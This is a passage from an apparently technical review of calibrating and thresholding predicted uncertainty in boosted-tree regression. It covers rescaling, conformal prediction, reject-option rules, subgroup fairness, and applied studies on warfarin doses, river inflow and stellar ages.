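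If the errors were Normal, this would mean $\sigma$ was about twice as large as it should be. But halving it would be a mistake if the variance is large because of rare, very bad outcomes. For one patient with zero days, NGBoost predicted a median of 47 and a 95% interval covering the full range, 0 to 89. Halving the spread would have understated the uncertainty. In the study's five example patients, the intervals were wide for the three with the fewest days and narrow for the two with the most, so a poor choice of distribution doesn't necessarily spoil the ranking.

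A model designed for this outcome did better than NGBoost, with an average CRPS of 2.95 days compared with 3.86. It uses boosted trees to predict the probabilities of 12 ranges of days and combines them into a distribution. Its 95% intervals covered 97% of outcomes. IBUG, which takes its variance from similar training cases, lets users choose the distribution after training. Brophy and Lowd tried nine distributions on validation data. On the Wine dataset, the best was a smoothed version of the similar cases' outcomes, with an NLL of 0.79, compared with 1.03 for CatBoost with a Normal distribution.

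### Rescaling with a single factor

The simplest correction multiplies every predicted standard deviation by the same factor $s$, estimated on cases that the model has not trained on. With $z$ as the error divided by the predicted standard deviation, the part of the average NLL that depends on $s$ is

$$\log s + \frac{\langle z^2\rangle}{2s^2},$$

which is lowest at $s = \sqrt{\langle z^2\rangle}$. If the squared standardised errors average 4, every spread doubles.

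Brophy and Lowd tested their own version of the correction, which multiplies each variance by a factor or adds a constant to it, on their 22 datasets. It significantly improved the CRPS on 17 datasets for CatBoost, 13 each for PGBM and IBUG, and 9 for NGBoost, and made it significantly worse on none. NGBoost's NLL improved significantly on only one dataset, probably because NLL had already been used to choose its number of rounds. They recommend the correction as a standard step, which seems reasonable because it takes almost no computation.

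The held-out errors include mistakes caused by limited training data, so the correction also makes up for some of the knowledge uncertainty missing from the predicted variance. But it applies the same adjustment to every case, so it doesn't show which cases have high knowledge uncertainty.

Neither kind of correction changes the order of the cases, so a rule that flags the most uncertain 10% of patients still flags the same patients, although a threshold in fixed units, such as 12 mg, will flag a different number. The order can change if a user rescales data and knowledge uncertainty separately before adding them. Suppose case G has a data variance of 40 and a knowledge variance of 5, and case H has 30 and 10. G has the higher total, 45 to 40, but multiplying the knowledge variance by 4 makes the totals 60 for G and 70 for H.

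### Heavy-tailed errors make the factor unstable

The factor depends on an average of squares, so a few extreme errors can determine it. In the earlier example, where one case in 1,000 had an error of 30 predicted standard deviations, that case alone would cause the correction to widen every interval by 38%.

Pernot (2024), in *Negative impact of heavy-tailed uncertainty and error distributions*, shows that this is a common problem. He compared two tests of average calibration on nine published sets of predictions, mostly of materials and molecular properties. One test uses $\langle z^2\rangle$, and the other compares the average squared error with the average predicted variance. The tests disagreed about calibration on five of the nine sets and on 19 of 33 further sets.

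Confidence intervals don't fully solve this. When Pernot simulated sets of 5,000 perfectly calibrated cases, the usual 95% interval for $\langle z^2\rangle$ should have contained the correct value, 1, in 95% of the sets. With the heaviest tails he tried, it did so in only about 65%. He recommends $\langle z^2\rangle$ over the comparison of averages because it is less sensitive to a few huge predicted variances, but warns that scaling factors derived from either can be unreliable. Recomputing the factor without the few largest errors is a sensible check. If it changes a lot, a single factor describes the miscalibration poorly.

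### Isotonic and bin-wise correction

A single factor is also inadequate if small predicted variances need a different correction from large ones. Isotonic regression instead maps predicted variances to corrected ones with a step function that never decreases. It sorts the held-out cases by predicted variance and averages neighbouring squared errors wherever a larger one comes before a smaller one. For example, sorted this way, squared errors of 4, 1, 9, 16 and 10 become corrected variances of 2.5, 2.5, 9, 13 and 13.

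Isotonic correction never reverses the order of two cases, but it creates many ties. Pernot found that after correction, the 13,885 molecules in the QM9 test set had only 138 different uncertainties. If a rule withholds the most uncertain 5%, the cutoff may therefore fall among dozens of molecules with the same value. Breaking ties by the original variance solves this.

Bin-wise scaling divides the held-out cases into groups by predicted spread and calculates a separate factor for each group. This can reverse the order of two cases on either side of a group boundary. If the factor is 1.5 for spreads up to 5 and 1.2 for larger ones, a spread of 5.0 becomes 7.5 and a spread of 5.1 becomes 6.1. Grouping cases by an input such as age, rather than by predicted spread, is meant to correct the spread for each kind of case.

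*Can bin-wise scaling improve consistency and adaptivity of prediction uncertainty* (Pernot, 2023) compared these methods on the QM9 molecules, using 10,000 other molecules to estimate the corrections. The neural networks' original uncertainties were about 1.8 times too large on average. Pernot tested each correction with the same 100-bin check as before, and the table shows the confidence interval for the share of bins that passed. Perfectly calibrated uncertainties would give an interval of 90–100%.

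| Correction | Bins by predicted spread | Bins by molecular mass | Bins by share of atoms other than C and H |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1–9% | 9–24% | 6–19% |
| Isotonic | 73–89% | 52–71% | 61–79% |
| 40 factors, by spread | 80–93% | 54–73% | 61–79% |
| 80 factors, by mass | 53–72% | 52–71% | 50–70% |
| 400 factors, by spread and mass | 63–81% | 61–79% | 58–77% |

Corrections based on the predicted spread worked fairly well across levels of spread, but much less well across kinds of molecule. This is expected because two groups with the same predicted spread get the same correction even if one has much larger errors. With corrections based on mass, 87–98% of the mass bins passed on the data used to estimate the factors, but the improvement did not carry over to new molecules. With 400 factors, each was estimated from only 25 molecules, and $\langle z^2\rangle$ on the test set was off by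 a factor of about 1.2 overall.

Pernot concludes that simple corrections after training are unlikely to make uncertainties reliable across both predicted spreads and inputs. He tested only one dataset, but the limitation is general, because reliable correction factors for many kinds of case require a lot of held-out data.

### Conformal prediction with a predicted spread

Conformal prediction corrects intervals instead of variances. The basic version puts the same margin around every prediction, which removes the warning. Dividing each held-out error by its predicted standard deviation keeps it:

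1. For each of $n$ calibration cases, which the model has not trained on, calculate the score $|y-\mu|/\sigma$.
2. Sort the scores and take the one at position $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$, rounded up, where $1-\alpha$ is the desired coverage. Call it $q$.
3. Give each new case the interval $\mu \pm q\sigma$.

*Scaling-Score Conformal Prediction for Multi-Target Regression* (2026) states this rule for scores in general. With 99 calibration cases and a target of 90%, the rule selects the 90th smallest score, because $0.9 \times 100 = 90$. If that score is 2.1, the intervals are $\mu \pm 2.1\sigma$. The multiplier under a Normal distribution would be 1.645, so the correction makes every interval 28% wider. For warfarin patient A, whose predicted spread is 8 mg, the margin grows from 13.2 to 16.8 mg. For patient B, whose predicted spread is 15 mg, it grows from 24.7 to 31.5 mg.

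The guarantee comes from an argument about ranks. If the new case comes from the same source as the calibration cases, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100 scores, so it has a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest calibration score. This doesn't require Normal errors or even a good model. Using ranks also makes the method robust to outliers, because an error of 30 standard deviations counts the same as any other score above $q$.

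The 90% coverage is an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 calibration cases, the coverage from one particular set typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points, and with 999 cases by about one. With fewer than nine cases, the rule gives infinitely wide intervals.

Like a single scaling factor, $q$ multiplies every spread by the same amount, so it doesn't change which cases have the widest intervals. Conformalised quantile regression, a version for models that predict quantiles, moves both ends of every interval outward or inward by the same amount, so it also preserves the order of their widths.

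### Why overall coverage can hide failure in the risky group

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) notes that applied papers occasionally misinterpret conformal intervals as measures of uncertainty for individual cases. The coverage guarantee holds on average over all cases, and no method can guarantee coverage for each case without assumptions about the distribution.

Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 4 mg for 80% of patients and 12 mg for the rest. A model that stopped training too early predicts 8 mg for the first group and 12 mg for the second. With many calibration cases and Normal errors, the conformal multiplier is 1.0.

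| Group | True spread | Predicted spread | Coverage before ($\pm1.645\sigma$) | Coverage after ($\pm1.0\sigma$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (80%) | 4 mg | 8 mg | 99.9% | 95% |
| Noisy (20%) | 12 mg | 12 mg | 90% | 68% |
| All | | | 98% | 90% |

The correction meets its overall target by making the intervals too narrow for the noisy group, whose original intervals were right. A rule that flags the widest intervals still picks the right patients, but a doctor who reviews those patients will see a range of doses that is too narrow.

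This happens because the scores are larger in one group than in the other. *Multivariate Standardized Residuals for Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives the condition that would prevent it, which is that the scores have the same distribution for all inputs. Dividing the residuals by $\sigma$ achieves this only if $\sigma$ is correct up to a common factor and the standardised errors have the same shape everywhere. A plain residual score does not meet the condition when the noise varies between inputs. In a simulation in *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025), ordinary conformal prediction with such a score had too little coverage in the hard region, and a better-suited score corrected this.

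Another solution, Mondrian conformal prediction, is to calibrate each group separately. According to *Conditional validity of heteroskedastic conformal regression* (2023), this guarantees coverage within every group as long as the calibration and new cases in that group are interchangeable. But it needs enough data in each group, and *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024) points out that data are often sparser where the noise is high. If the high-variance group contains only 10 calibration cases, the 90% rule uses the largest of their scores, so a single patient determines the width of the intervals for the whole group.

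Separate calibration doesn't help if conditions change later. The argument about ranks fails when new cases tend to have larger scores than the calibration cases. This happened under the hard shifts in engineering data, where the coverage of conformal intervals fell well short of its target. A scaling factor estimated under the old conditions has the same weakness.

### River inflow at the Sattarkhan Dam

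Abdi, Sattari and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Predicting River Discharge Using Probabilistic Machine Learning*, applied several of these corrections to predictions of daily inflow at a dam in north-western Iran. Of 8,952 daily measurements from 1996 to 2022, they used the earliest 5,968 to train NGBoost and PGBM and the latest 2,980 to test them. The only inputs were the inflows on the previous three days. The median inflow was 1.1 m³/s and the highest was 43.4 m³/s, so the models had to predict rare and extreme floods.

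| Before conformal correction | NGBoost | PGBM |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE (m³/s) | 0.833 | 0.909 |
| Average absolute error (m³/s) | 0.375 | 0.388 |
| Average predicted standard deviation (m³/s) | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| Average width of a 90% Normal interval (m³/s) | 1.61 | 0.07 |
| CRPS | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| NLL | 1.44 | 909 |

The interval widths are 3.29 times the average standard deviations. The size of PGBM's predicted spread was useless. Its CRPS was almost the same as its average absolute error, so its distributions were hardly better than point predictions. The two models' point predictions were about equally accurate, so point accuracy indicates little about the quality of the variance. Abdi and colleagues blame the poor spread on underfitting or a misspecified model. The result is still surprising, because they had tuned both models for the NLL on held-out training data.

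They describe NGBoost's predictions as appropriately uncertain, but their own figures suggest that its variances were also too small. For Normal forecasts, the average NLL is

$$\tfrac12\log(2\pi) + \langle\log\sigma\rangle + \tfrac12\langle z^2\rangle.$$

The average of $\log\sigma$ can't exceed the logarithm of the average $\sigma$. Therefore $\langle z^2\rangle$, which should be 1, must be at least 2.5 for NGBoost and at least 1,800 for PGBM. Correcting this with a single factor would mean widening NGBoost's spreads by at least 57%. But a few badly missed floods may account for much of the excess, so intervals for ordinary days may not need as much widening.

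Abdi and colleagues did not report coverage before correction. They tried three conformal methods with a target of 90% coverage: the basic split version, conformalised quantile regression, and CV+. CV+ trains five models, each leaving out a different fifth of the training data, and collects each model's errors on the part it left out. CV+ therefore uses all the training data for calibration, but at a 90% target its formal guarantee is only 80% coverage.

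The split version gave the narrowest intervals for both models but missed the 90% coverage target, which only NGBoost with CV+ reached. Abdi and colleagues suggest that CV+ handles the dependence between successive days better because it averages over different periods. This explanation is plausible but hard to establish from one river and one test period.

The result is less encouraging for a warning signal. The split and CV+ methods apparently did not divide the residuals by the predicted spread. If so, their corrected intervals would not use NGBoost's variance and would be about equally wide on calm days and on days when a flood was likely. Quantile regression, the only one of the three methods designed to vary interval width with the conditions, did not reach the target. With all three methods, NGBoost's intervals missed a few of the largest inflows, when a dam operator most needs a warning.

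## Turning a variance into a decision to withhold a prediction

Even a perfectly calibrated variance does not determine when to withhold a prediction. A doctor who can't review every predicted dose needs a variance threshold to choose which ones to review, and the right threshold depends on how harmful a large error would be compared with the burden of a review.

### The best rule when withholding has a price

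Denis, Hebiri and Zaoui (2020), in *Regression with reject option and application to kNN*, derived the best rule for a simple version of this problem. Each prediction costs its squared error, and withholding one costs a fixed price $\lambda$. If $f^*(x)$ is the true mean outcome for inputs $x$ and $\sigma^2(x)$ is the true noise variance, the rule with the lowest expected cost is

$$\text{predict } f^*(x) \text{ if } \sigma^2(x) \le \lambda, \text{ and withhold otherwise.}$$

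The penalty for withholding a prediction is in squared units, so $\lambda = 100$ means that withholding a predicted dose counts as much as an error of 10 mg. If the true standard deviations for warfarin patients A and B are 8 and 15 mg, their variances are 64 and 225, so the rule gives a prediction for A and withholds the one for B.

The proof is short. If the model predicts $f(x)$, its expected squared error is again the noise variance plus the squared gap, $\sigma^2(x)+(f^*(x)-f(x))^2$. The average cost over all cases is therefore

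$$\lambda + \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\sigma^2(X)+(f^*(X)-f(X))^2-\lambda\big)\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{predict}\}\Big].$$

The squared gap can't be negative, so the best prediction is $f^*$, which makes the gap zero. That leaves $\sigma^2-\lambda$, so predicting lowers the loss exactly when $\sigma^2<\lambda$.

*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) arrives at the same rule, but because the variance is hard to estimate, it trains a yes-or-no classifier to decide when to withhold a prediction.

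### Withholding a fixed share of predictions

In practice, few users can name a price in squared milligrams, and a given price may lead to far more reviews than anyone has time for. Denis and colleagues therefore also solve the problem for a fixed rejection rate $\varepsilon$. The best rule withholds the share $\varepsilon$ of cases with the highest noise variance, so the threshold is the $(1-\varepsilon)$ quantile of $\sigma^2(X)$. Their procedure for estimating it is:

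1. Fit the mean and the variance on training cases with known outcomes.
2. Predict the variance for $N$ other cases, whose outcomes nobody needs to know.
3. Sort these variances and take the value at position $(1-\varepsilon)N$ as the threshold.
4. Withhold the prediction for any new case above it.

With 1,000 extra cases and a 20% rejection rate, the threshold is the 800th smallest variance. A hospital could set it using new patients whose stable doses are still unknown. The actual rejection rate typically differs from the 20% target by about 1.3 percentage points, and this gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of extra cases. This holds even if the variance estimate is poor, but the rule may then withhold predictions for the wrong cases.

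The guarantee requires that no two cases have the same variance. Trees often give many cases identical values, so the procedure adds a tiny random number to each variance to break ties.

Withholding a fixed share of predictions is risky when conditions change. Suppose 10% of days on a river are hard to predict and the rule withholds 10% of forecasts. If a stormy season raises the share of hard days to 30%, the rule would still issue at least two-thirds of the hard forecasts. A fixed variance threshold would withhold more of them, but more forecasts would then need review.

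Denis and colleagues tested the procedure on measurements of aircraft wing noise and of chemicals' toxicity to fish. With a random forest, withholding half of the noise predictions halved the mean squared error of the rest. With a support vector machine, another regression method, the error on the toxicity data did not fall steadily as they withheld more predictions. They suspected that the variance estimate was poor, and when they kept the support vector machine's predictions but took the variance from a random forest, the error fell as expected. One model's variance can therefore be a useful warning about another model's predictions, though this evidence comes from only one dataset.

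### A small noise variance can hide a large error

The best rule assumes that the model predicts the true mean. For any other model, the extra cost compared with the best rule is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[(f^*-f)^2\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{predict}\}\Big] + \mathbb{E}\Big[|\sigma^2-\lambda|\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{decision differs from the best rule's}\}\Big].$$

The left-hand term is the loss from inaccurate predictions, and the right-hand term is the loss from withholding the wrong cases. For example, we can take two cases, J and K, and a penalty of 5.

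| | Case J | Case K |
|---|---|---|
| Noise variance | 9 | 1 |
| Gap between the prediction and the true mean | 0 | 4 |
| Expected squared error | 9 | 17 |
| Decision based on noise variance | Withhold | Predict |

A rule based on noise variance withholds the prediction for J and makes one for K, although K's expected squared error is almost twice as large. The formula attributes K's extra loss of 16 entirely to inaccurate prediction and none of it to the decision to predict, because the best rule would also have predicted for K, but with the correct mean. The total loss for the two cases is $5+17=22$, whereas withholding both predictions would give a loss of 10.

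For a model already in use, the cost formula in the proof gives a better rule, which is to withhold when $\sigma^2+(f^*-f)^2$ exceeds $\lambda$. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) similarly shows that if all predictions are equally valuable, the best quantity to threshold is the model's expected loss given the inputs, which for squared error is this sum. A variance fitted with the NLL can include K's model error if that error also affected the training cases, but not if it arises only on unfamiliar inputs.

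*Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (Franc and Paplham, 2025) proposes withholding predictions based on regret instead, which is how much worse the model is expected to do than the best possible predictor. For squared error, regret is the expected squared gap between their two predictions, so it is 0 for J and 16 for K. A rule based on regret passes J and flags K, the opposite of the noise rule. This makes sense if the reviewer sees the same inputs as the model, because nobody could predict J better from those inputs. If the reviewer can order another test, J is worth flagging too.

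Regret is unknown in practice, so Franc and Paplham estimate it as knowledge uncertainty. On simulated data, using this estimate reduced the regret of the accepted predictions more than using total uncertainty did. The two were nearly equal with small training sets, but noise dominated total uncertainty as the data grew. The test was easy because the method is designed to minimize regret and the model had the same form as the true function. The estimate would miss an error like K's that all plausible models share. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) treats risk and regret as separate measures of a model that can withhold predictions, which is sensible because they give such different results for J and K.

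### What a threshold catches

In the earlier example of perfect variances, half the cases have a standard deviation of 1 and half have 3. Suppose that any error larger than 3 in either direction is harmful. A variance threshold anywhere between 1 and 9 flags the noisy half.

| | Flag nothing | Flag a random half | Flag the noisy half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error of the rest | 5 | 5 | 1 |
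| Harmful errors caught | 0% | 50% | 99% |
| Flags that are harmful errors | – | 16% | 32% |

An error larger than the tolerance of 3 has a probability of 31.7% in the noisy half and 0.27% in the other half. Flagging the noisy half therefore catches $31.7/(31.7+0.27)$, or about 99%, of the harmful errors, but about 68% of the flagged predictions are acceptable. The variances here are already exact, so improving the variance estimates can't reduce these false alarms. With Normal errors, a flag is more likely right than wrong only if the standard deviation is more than about 1.48 times the tolerance, or about 4.4 here.

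Whether so many unnecessary flags are acceptable depends on the cost of a review relative to the cost of a harmful error. If a review always prevents the harm, flagging a case is worthwhile when the probability of a harmful error is greater than the first cost divided by the second. This is true in the noisy half if a harmful error costs more than about three reviews, and in the other half if it costs more than 370.

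### Variance, relative spread or the probability of a large error

Which cases a threshold flags depends on what it measures. The table shows Normal predictions for two more hypothetical warfarin patients.

| | Patient L | Patient M |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted dose (mg/week) | 15 | 50 |
| Predicted standard deviation (mg/week) | 5 | 9 |
| Relative spread | 33% | 18% |
| Probability of an error above 10 mg | 5% | 27% |
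| Probability of an error above 20% of the predicted dose | 55% | 27% |

A threshold on variance would flag M first, and one on relative spread (the standard deviation divided by the prediction) would flag L first. The choice again depends on whether absolute or relative errors matter more. If the distributions are Normal and centred on the prediction, ranking cases by variance gives the same order as ranking them by the probability that the error exceeds a fixed tolerance. Ranking by relative spread does the same for a tolerance proportional to the prediction. Relative spread is unsuitable for outcomes that can be close to zero or negative. For example, a temperature forecast of 0.5 °C with a standard deviation of 1 °C has a relative spread of 200%, but converting both to Fahrenheit reduces it to about 5%.

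People can understand a probability and set a limit on it without knowing what a typical variance looks like. A probability is also more sensitive to the shape of the distribution than the variance is. In an earlier example, patient C had a 3% chance of needing a dose far above the prediction, while patient D's dose had a Normal distribution with a standard deviation of 7 mg. For a tolerance of 10 mg, the probability of a larger error is 3% for C and 15% for D. For a tolerance of 20 mg, it is still 3% for C but only 0.4% for D, so the order reverses.

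### Withholding based on the CRPS

Dombry and Zaoui (2025), in *Distributional regression with reject option*, extend the theory to models that output a whole distribution. They replace squared error with the CRPS. Again, the best rule withholds a prediction when its expected loss is too high, even if the model is perfect. For a true distribution with cumulative distribution function $F$, that expected loss is the CRPS entropy:

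$$\text{Ent}(F) = \int F(u)\,\big(1-F(u)\big)\,du.$$

At each value $u$, the integrand is largest when the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below $u$, and zero when it is certain to fall on one side. *Rejection via Learning Density Ratios* (Soen, Husain and colleagues, 2024) gives the corresponding result for classification, which holds for any proper scoring rule. The best rule withholds a prediction when the expected loss exceeds a threshold.

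For a Normal distribution, the CRPS entropy is $\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$, which ranks cases in the same order as the variance. Switching to it would therefore not change which cases NGBoost flags with its default distribution. The order can change for other distributions. The CRPS entropy is about 2.5 mg for patient C and 3.9 mg for patient D, so D ranks as riskier even though C has the larger variance. This happens because the CRPS gives less weight to rare, very large errors, which makes it a poor basis for a threshold if those errors are the main danger.

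Dombry and Zaoui set the threshold using cases without known outcomes, as in the procedure above. They tested it on three datasets with a random forest and a nearest-neighbour method, both of which predict distributions. The table shows the average CRPS of the predictions that were not withheld.

| Share withheld | Concrete, forest | Concrete, neighbours | Wing noise, forest | Wing noise, neighbours |
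|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.55 | 5.80 | 1.53 | 3.41 |
| 20% | 3.04 | 5.17 | 1.34 | 3.18 |
| 50% | 2.61 | 4.56 | 1.11 | 2.73 |
| 90% | 1.92 | 3.63 | 0.78 | 2.10 |

Withholding half of the forest's predictions reduced its CRPS by a little over a quarter on both datasets. But the forest with nothing withheld did better than the nearest-neighbour method with 90% withheld. Switching to a better model, if one is available, may lower CRPS much more than a strict threshold would.

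### Allowing for error in the estimated variance

An estimated variance can fall below the threshold $\lambda$ by chance, especially where there are few training cases. In *Selective Nonparametric Regression via Testing*, Noskov, Fishkov and Panov (2023) therefore accept a prediction only if a statistical test rejects the hypothesis that the true variance is at least $\lambda$.

Their method estimates the mean and the variance from nearby training cases. In its simplest form, where $m$ cases lie within a set distance and all count equally, it accepts a prediction only if

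$$\hat\sigma^2 \le \lambda\left(1 - z\sqrt{\frac{2}{m}}\right).$$

Here $\hat\sigma^2$ is the estimated variance, and $\sqrt{2/m}$ is roughly the relative random error of a variance estimated from $m$ Normal outcomes. With $z = 1.645$, the chance of accepting a case whose true variance is $\lambda$ or more is about 5%. Setting $z = 0$ gives the ordinary threshold. For a standard deviation limit of 8 mg, $\lambda = 64$ and the test gives the following results.

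| Nearby training cases | Largest estimated standard deviation accepted |
|---|---|
| 200 | 7.3 mg |
| 50 | 6.6 mg |
| 20 | 5.5 mg |
| 10 | 4.1 mg |
| 5 | None |

With five neighbours, the method withholds the prediction regardless of the estimate, so the test also catches unfamiliar inputs. However, it withholds more good predictions whose true variance is just below the limit.

Noskov and colleagues tried this on the wing noise data, with most test cases at higher angles of attack than most training cases. At the same acceptance rate, stricter tests gave a lower mean squared error than the ordinary threshold, but they could not reach high acceptance rates because they withheld every prediction in sparse regions.

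NGBoost has no equivalent of $m$, so a boosted model would need a separate check on the inputs, such as the Mahalanobis distance. Counting the training cases that share a leaf with the new case would not be enough, because the count would not fall as the new case moved further beyond the last split.

*From Conformal Predictions to Confidence Regions* (2024) instead withholds predictions with long conformal intervals. In its numerical tests, the estimated variance was often too small, while the interval length was often an upper limit on the true standard deviation. Withholding by interval length requires a conformal method whose intervals vary in length from case to case.

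### Thresholds with a guaranteed risk

Bai and Jin guarantee a limit on harm even if the predicted variances are poor. Their simplest rule needs $n$ calibration cases. For each one, the loss $L_i$ is 1 if the error exceeded the tolerance and 0 otherwise. The rule trusts a new prediction with predicted spread $s$ if

$$\frac{1+\sum_{i=1}^n L_i\,\mathbf{1}\{s_i \le s\}}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

With 999 calibration cases and $\alpha = 1\%$, the rule accepts a prediction if at most nine of the calibration cases with the same or a smaller spread had harmful errors. In the example with standard deviations of 1 and 3, about one of the roughly 500 easy cases would have a harmful error, so the rule accepts predictions for easy cases. For noisy cases the count is about 160, so the rule withholds those predictions.

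The rule guarantees that a new case has at most a 1% chance of being both trusted and harmful. This holds for any model and any measure of spread, as long as the new case comes from the same source as the calibration cases. If the spreads rank the errors badly, fewer predictions qualify as trusted. The method also works for squared error, but only if the user sets a maximum loss, because it requires bounded losses.

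This guarantee can be misleading when few cases are trusted. If only 5% are trusted, a 1% overall risk is compatible with harmful errors in 20% of the trusted predictions. Bai and Jin therefore offer another version that limits the average loss per trusted case. It gives each of $m$ new cases a score called an e-value, which is large when there is strong evidence that the loss is small. The trusted cases are the largest group of $k$ cases whose e-values are all at least $m/(\alpha k)$. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) explains that the risk per trusted case is harder to guarantee because it is a ratio whose denominator, the number of trusted cases, is random.

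Another approach is to require that an upper confidence limit on the rate of harmful errors be below the target. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes a version based on the exact binomial limit, which also applies to regression with a fixed tolerance. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of accepted predictions are harmful, a user needs at least 299 accepted calibration cases, even if none had a harmful error.

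For users who also want intervals, *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) chooses which cases to accept and then gives prediction sets with guarantees for those cases.

### When withholding makes a subgroup worse off

A threshold that reduces the average error can still increase it for some groups. Shah, Bu and colleagues (2021) found this in *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria* when they predicted the yearly medical costs of 662 women and 338 men. As the model withheld more of its most uncertain predictions, the error fell for the remaining women but rose for the remaining men.

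They recreated the effect with simulated data. Two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, vary between 0 and 1, and the mean outcome is the same function of them in both groups. The noise variance is $0.1x_1+0.15x_2$ for the majority, which makes up 90% of cases, and $0.1x_1+0.15(1-x_2)$ for the minority. A model that doesn't know the group can at best learn the weighted average of the two variances. At $x_1 = 0.5$ this gives:

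| | $x_2 = 0$ | $x_2 = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Variance the model learns | 0.065 | 0.185 |
| True variance, majority | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| True variance, minority | 0.20 | 0.05 |

The learned variance is nearly correct for the majority, but in the minority it is lower for noisier cases. A strict threshold keeps the cases with low $x_2$, which are the noisiest ones in the minority. Separate retention curves for each group would reveal the problem, but an overall reliability diagram would not, because the variance is still well calibrated over the whole population.

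Shah and colleagues propose a fairness criterion called monotonic selective risk, which requires each group's mean squared error to fall as the model withholds more predictions. They prove that a model meets the criterion if it estimates the mean and variance from features that have the same relationship to both in every group. In the simulation, using only $x_1$ to estimate the variance meets the criterion but slightly raises the overall error.

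For real data, they add a penalty to the training of neural networks. One version penalizes features if knowing a person's group would improve the predicted distribution. The other does the same separately for the mean and the variance. Both require group labels only during training. The table shows the area under the curve of error against the share of predictions kept, where lower is better. The crime data cover 1,994 US communities, and the minority group consists of those where at least 20% of the population is Black.

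| Data and penalty | Minority, without | Minority, with | Majority, without | Majority, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical costs, distribution | 0.0442 | 0.0167 | 0.0342 | 0.0207 |
| Medical costs, mean and variance | 0.0175 | 0.0120 | 0.0129 | 0.0087 |
| Crime, distribution | 0.0345 | 0.0296 | 0.0040 | 0.0045 |
| Crime, mean and variance | 0.0442 | 0.0375 | 0.0060 | 0.0082 |

The penalties helped the minority in every row, but they slightly worsened the majority's results on the crime data. The medical test set had only about 200 people, and its results varied a lot between runs. These results don't show that the penalties work for boosted trees. Where the law and the application allow it, a simpler solution is to give the model the group as an input, so it can learn a separate variance for each group.

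A threshold can also withhold predictions unfairly. In the warfarin study, NGBoost's intervals were much wider on average for patients recorded as Black or African-American than for the other groups in the earlier table. A 40 mg limit on interval width would therefore probably withhold most predictions for Black patients and far fewer for others. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) describes a similar problem in classification, where confidence thresholds withhold predictions most often for the smallest subgroups. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that this can amplify existing disparities. The harm depends on what happens after a prediction is withheld, since prompt review by a specialist may be better than a prediction, but a long wait may be worse.

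*FairlyUncertain* (2024), a benchmark of uncertainty and fairness, reports a more encouraging result. Without any special adjustment, a model trained with a Normal NLL, NGBoost's default, was substantially fairer than a standard regression model. But the benchmark's fairness measure adapts statistical parity, which compares the predictions that different groups receive, so it doesn't test whether withholding predictions increases a group's errors.

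Risk guarantees have the same weakness as overall coverage. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* points out that a single threshold can keep risk within the limit overall but not in a minority group. As with coverage, checking each group separately requires enough cases in each. The warfarin test set has 52 patients recorded as Black or African American. Even if the model made a prediction for all of them and none had a harmful error, the 95% upper limit on the rate of harmful errors would be 5.6%.

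## Field studies, competing warning signals and what users do with a flag

A variance threshold catches bad predictions only if predictions with higher variance tend to have larger errors on the task at hand. Benchmarks can't establish this for a particular hospital or power plant, so anyone applying a boosted model to a real problem should ideally check this relationship on held-out cases. Applied studies often check something else, such as interval coverage or average CRPS.

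### The ages of 15 million stars

Astronomers can't observe a star's age directly, and the most precise estimates require observing each star's oscillations for a long time. In *Probabilistic Stellar Age Estimation for Gaia XP Stars with NGBoost*, Hou, Wu and colleagues (2026) predicted ages from temperature, surface gravity and four measures of chemical composition. They trained NGBoost on about 95,000 stars with ages from an earlier catalogue, tested it on about 27,000 others, and published predictions for 15.2 million.

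The catalogue ages also contain errors, which standard NGBoost would treat as part of the noise. Hou and colleagues therefore changed the loss so that it compares each squared prediction error with $\sigma^2+s^2$, where $s$ is the published error in the star's catalogue age. If the prediction errors for a group of stars have a typical size of 1.5 billion years and $s$ is 0.9 billion, the best $\sigma$ is $\sqrt{1.5^2-0.9^2}$, or 1.2 billion years. This correction is sensible, but if the published errors are too large, the predicted $\sigma$ will be too small.

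Hou and colleagues also accounted for measurement errors in the inputs. They drew 200 slightly different versions of each star's inputs and ran them all through the model. The total variance is the average of the 200 predicted variances plus the variance of the 200 predicted means.

On the test stars, the predictions were 0.12 billion years too low on average, with a scatter of 1.20 billion years. Hou and colleagues plotted predicted age against catalogue age and coloured each star by its uncertainty. Stars far from the diagonal generally had larger uncertainties. This compares spread with error on held-out cases, but only by eye, and they report no rank correlation, retention curve or coverage. (A numerical test of calibration would have to add $s^2$ to the predicted variance, because the test ages are just as uncertain as the training ages.)

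They recommend selecting reliable ages by their uncertainty, and did so when comparing their results with three other catalogues. They kept only stars with a total uncertainty below 1.4 billion years, and the differences between their ages and the other catalogues' still had a standard deviation of 1.5 to 1.8 billion years. Readers cannot tell how much the selection helped without the same figure for the stars above the cut-off.

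The published catalogue also leaves out stars with any input outside the range of the training data. This is a useful precaution because NGBoost's predicted variance stays flat beyond that range, but it misses stars whose inputs are each within range but form a combination absent from the training data.

### Deaths in armed conflict

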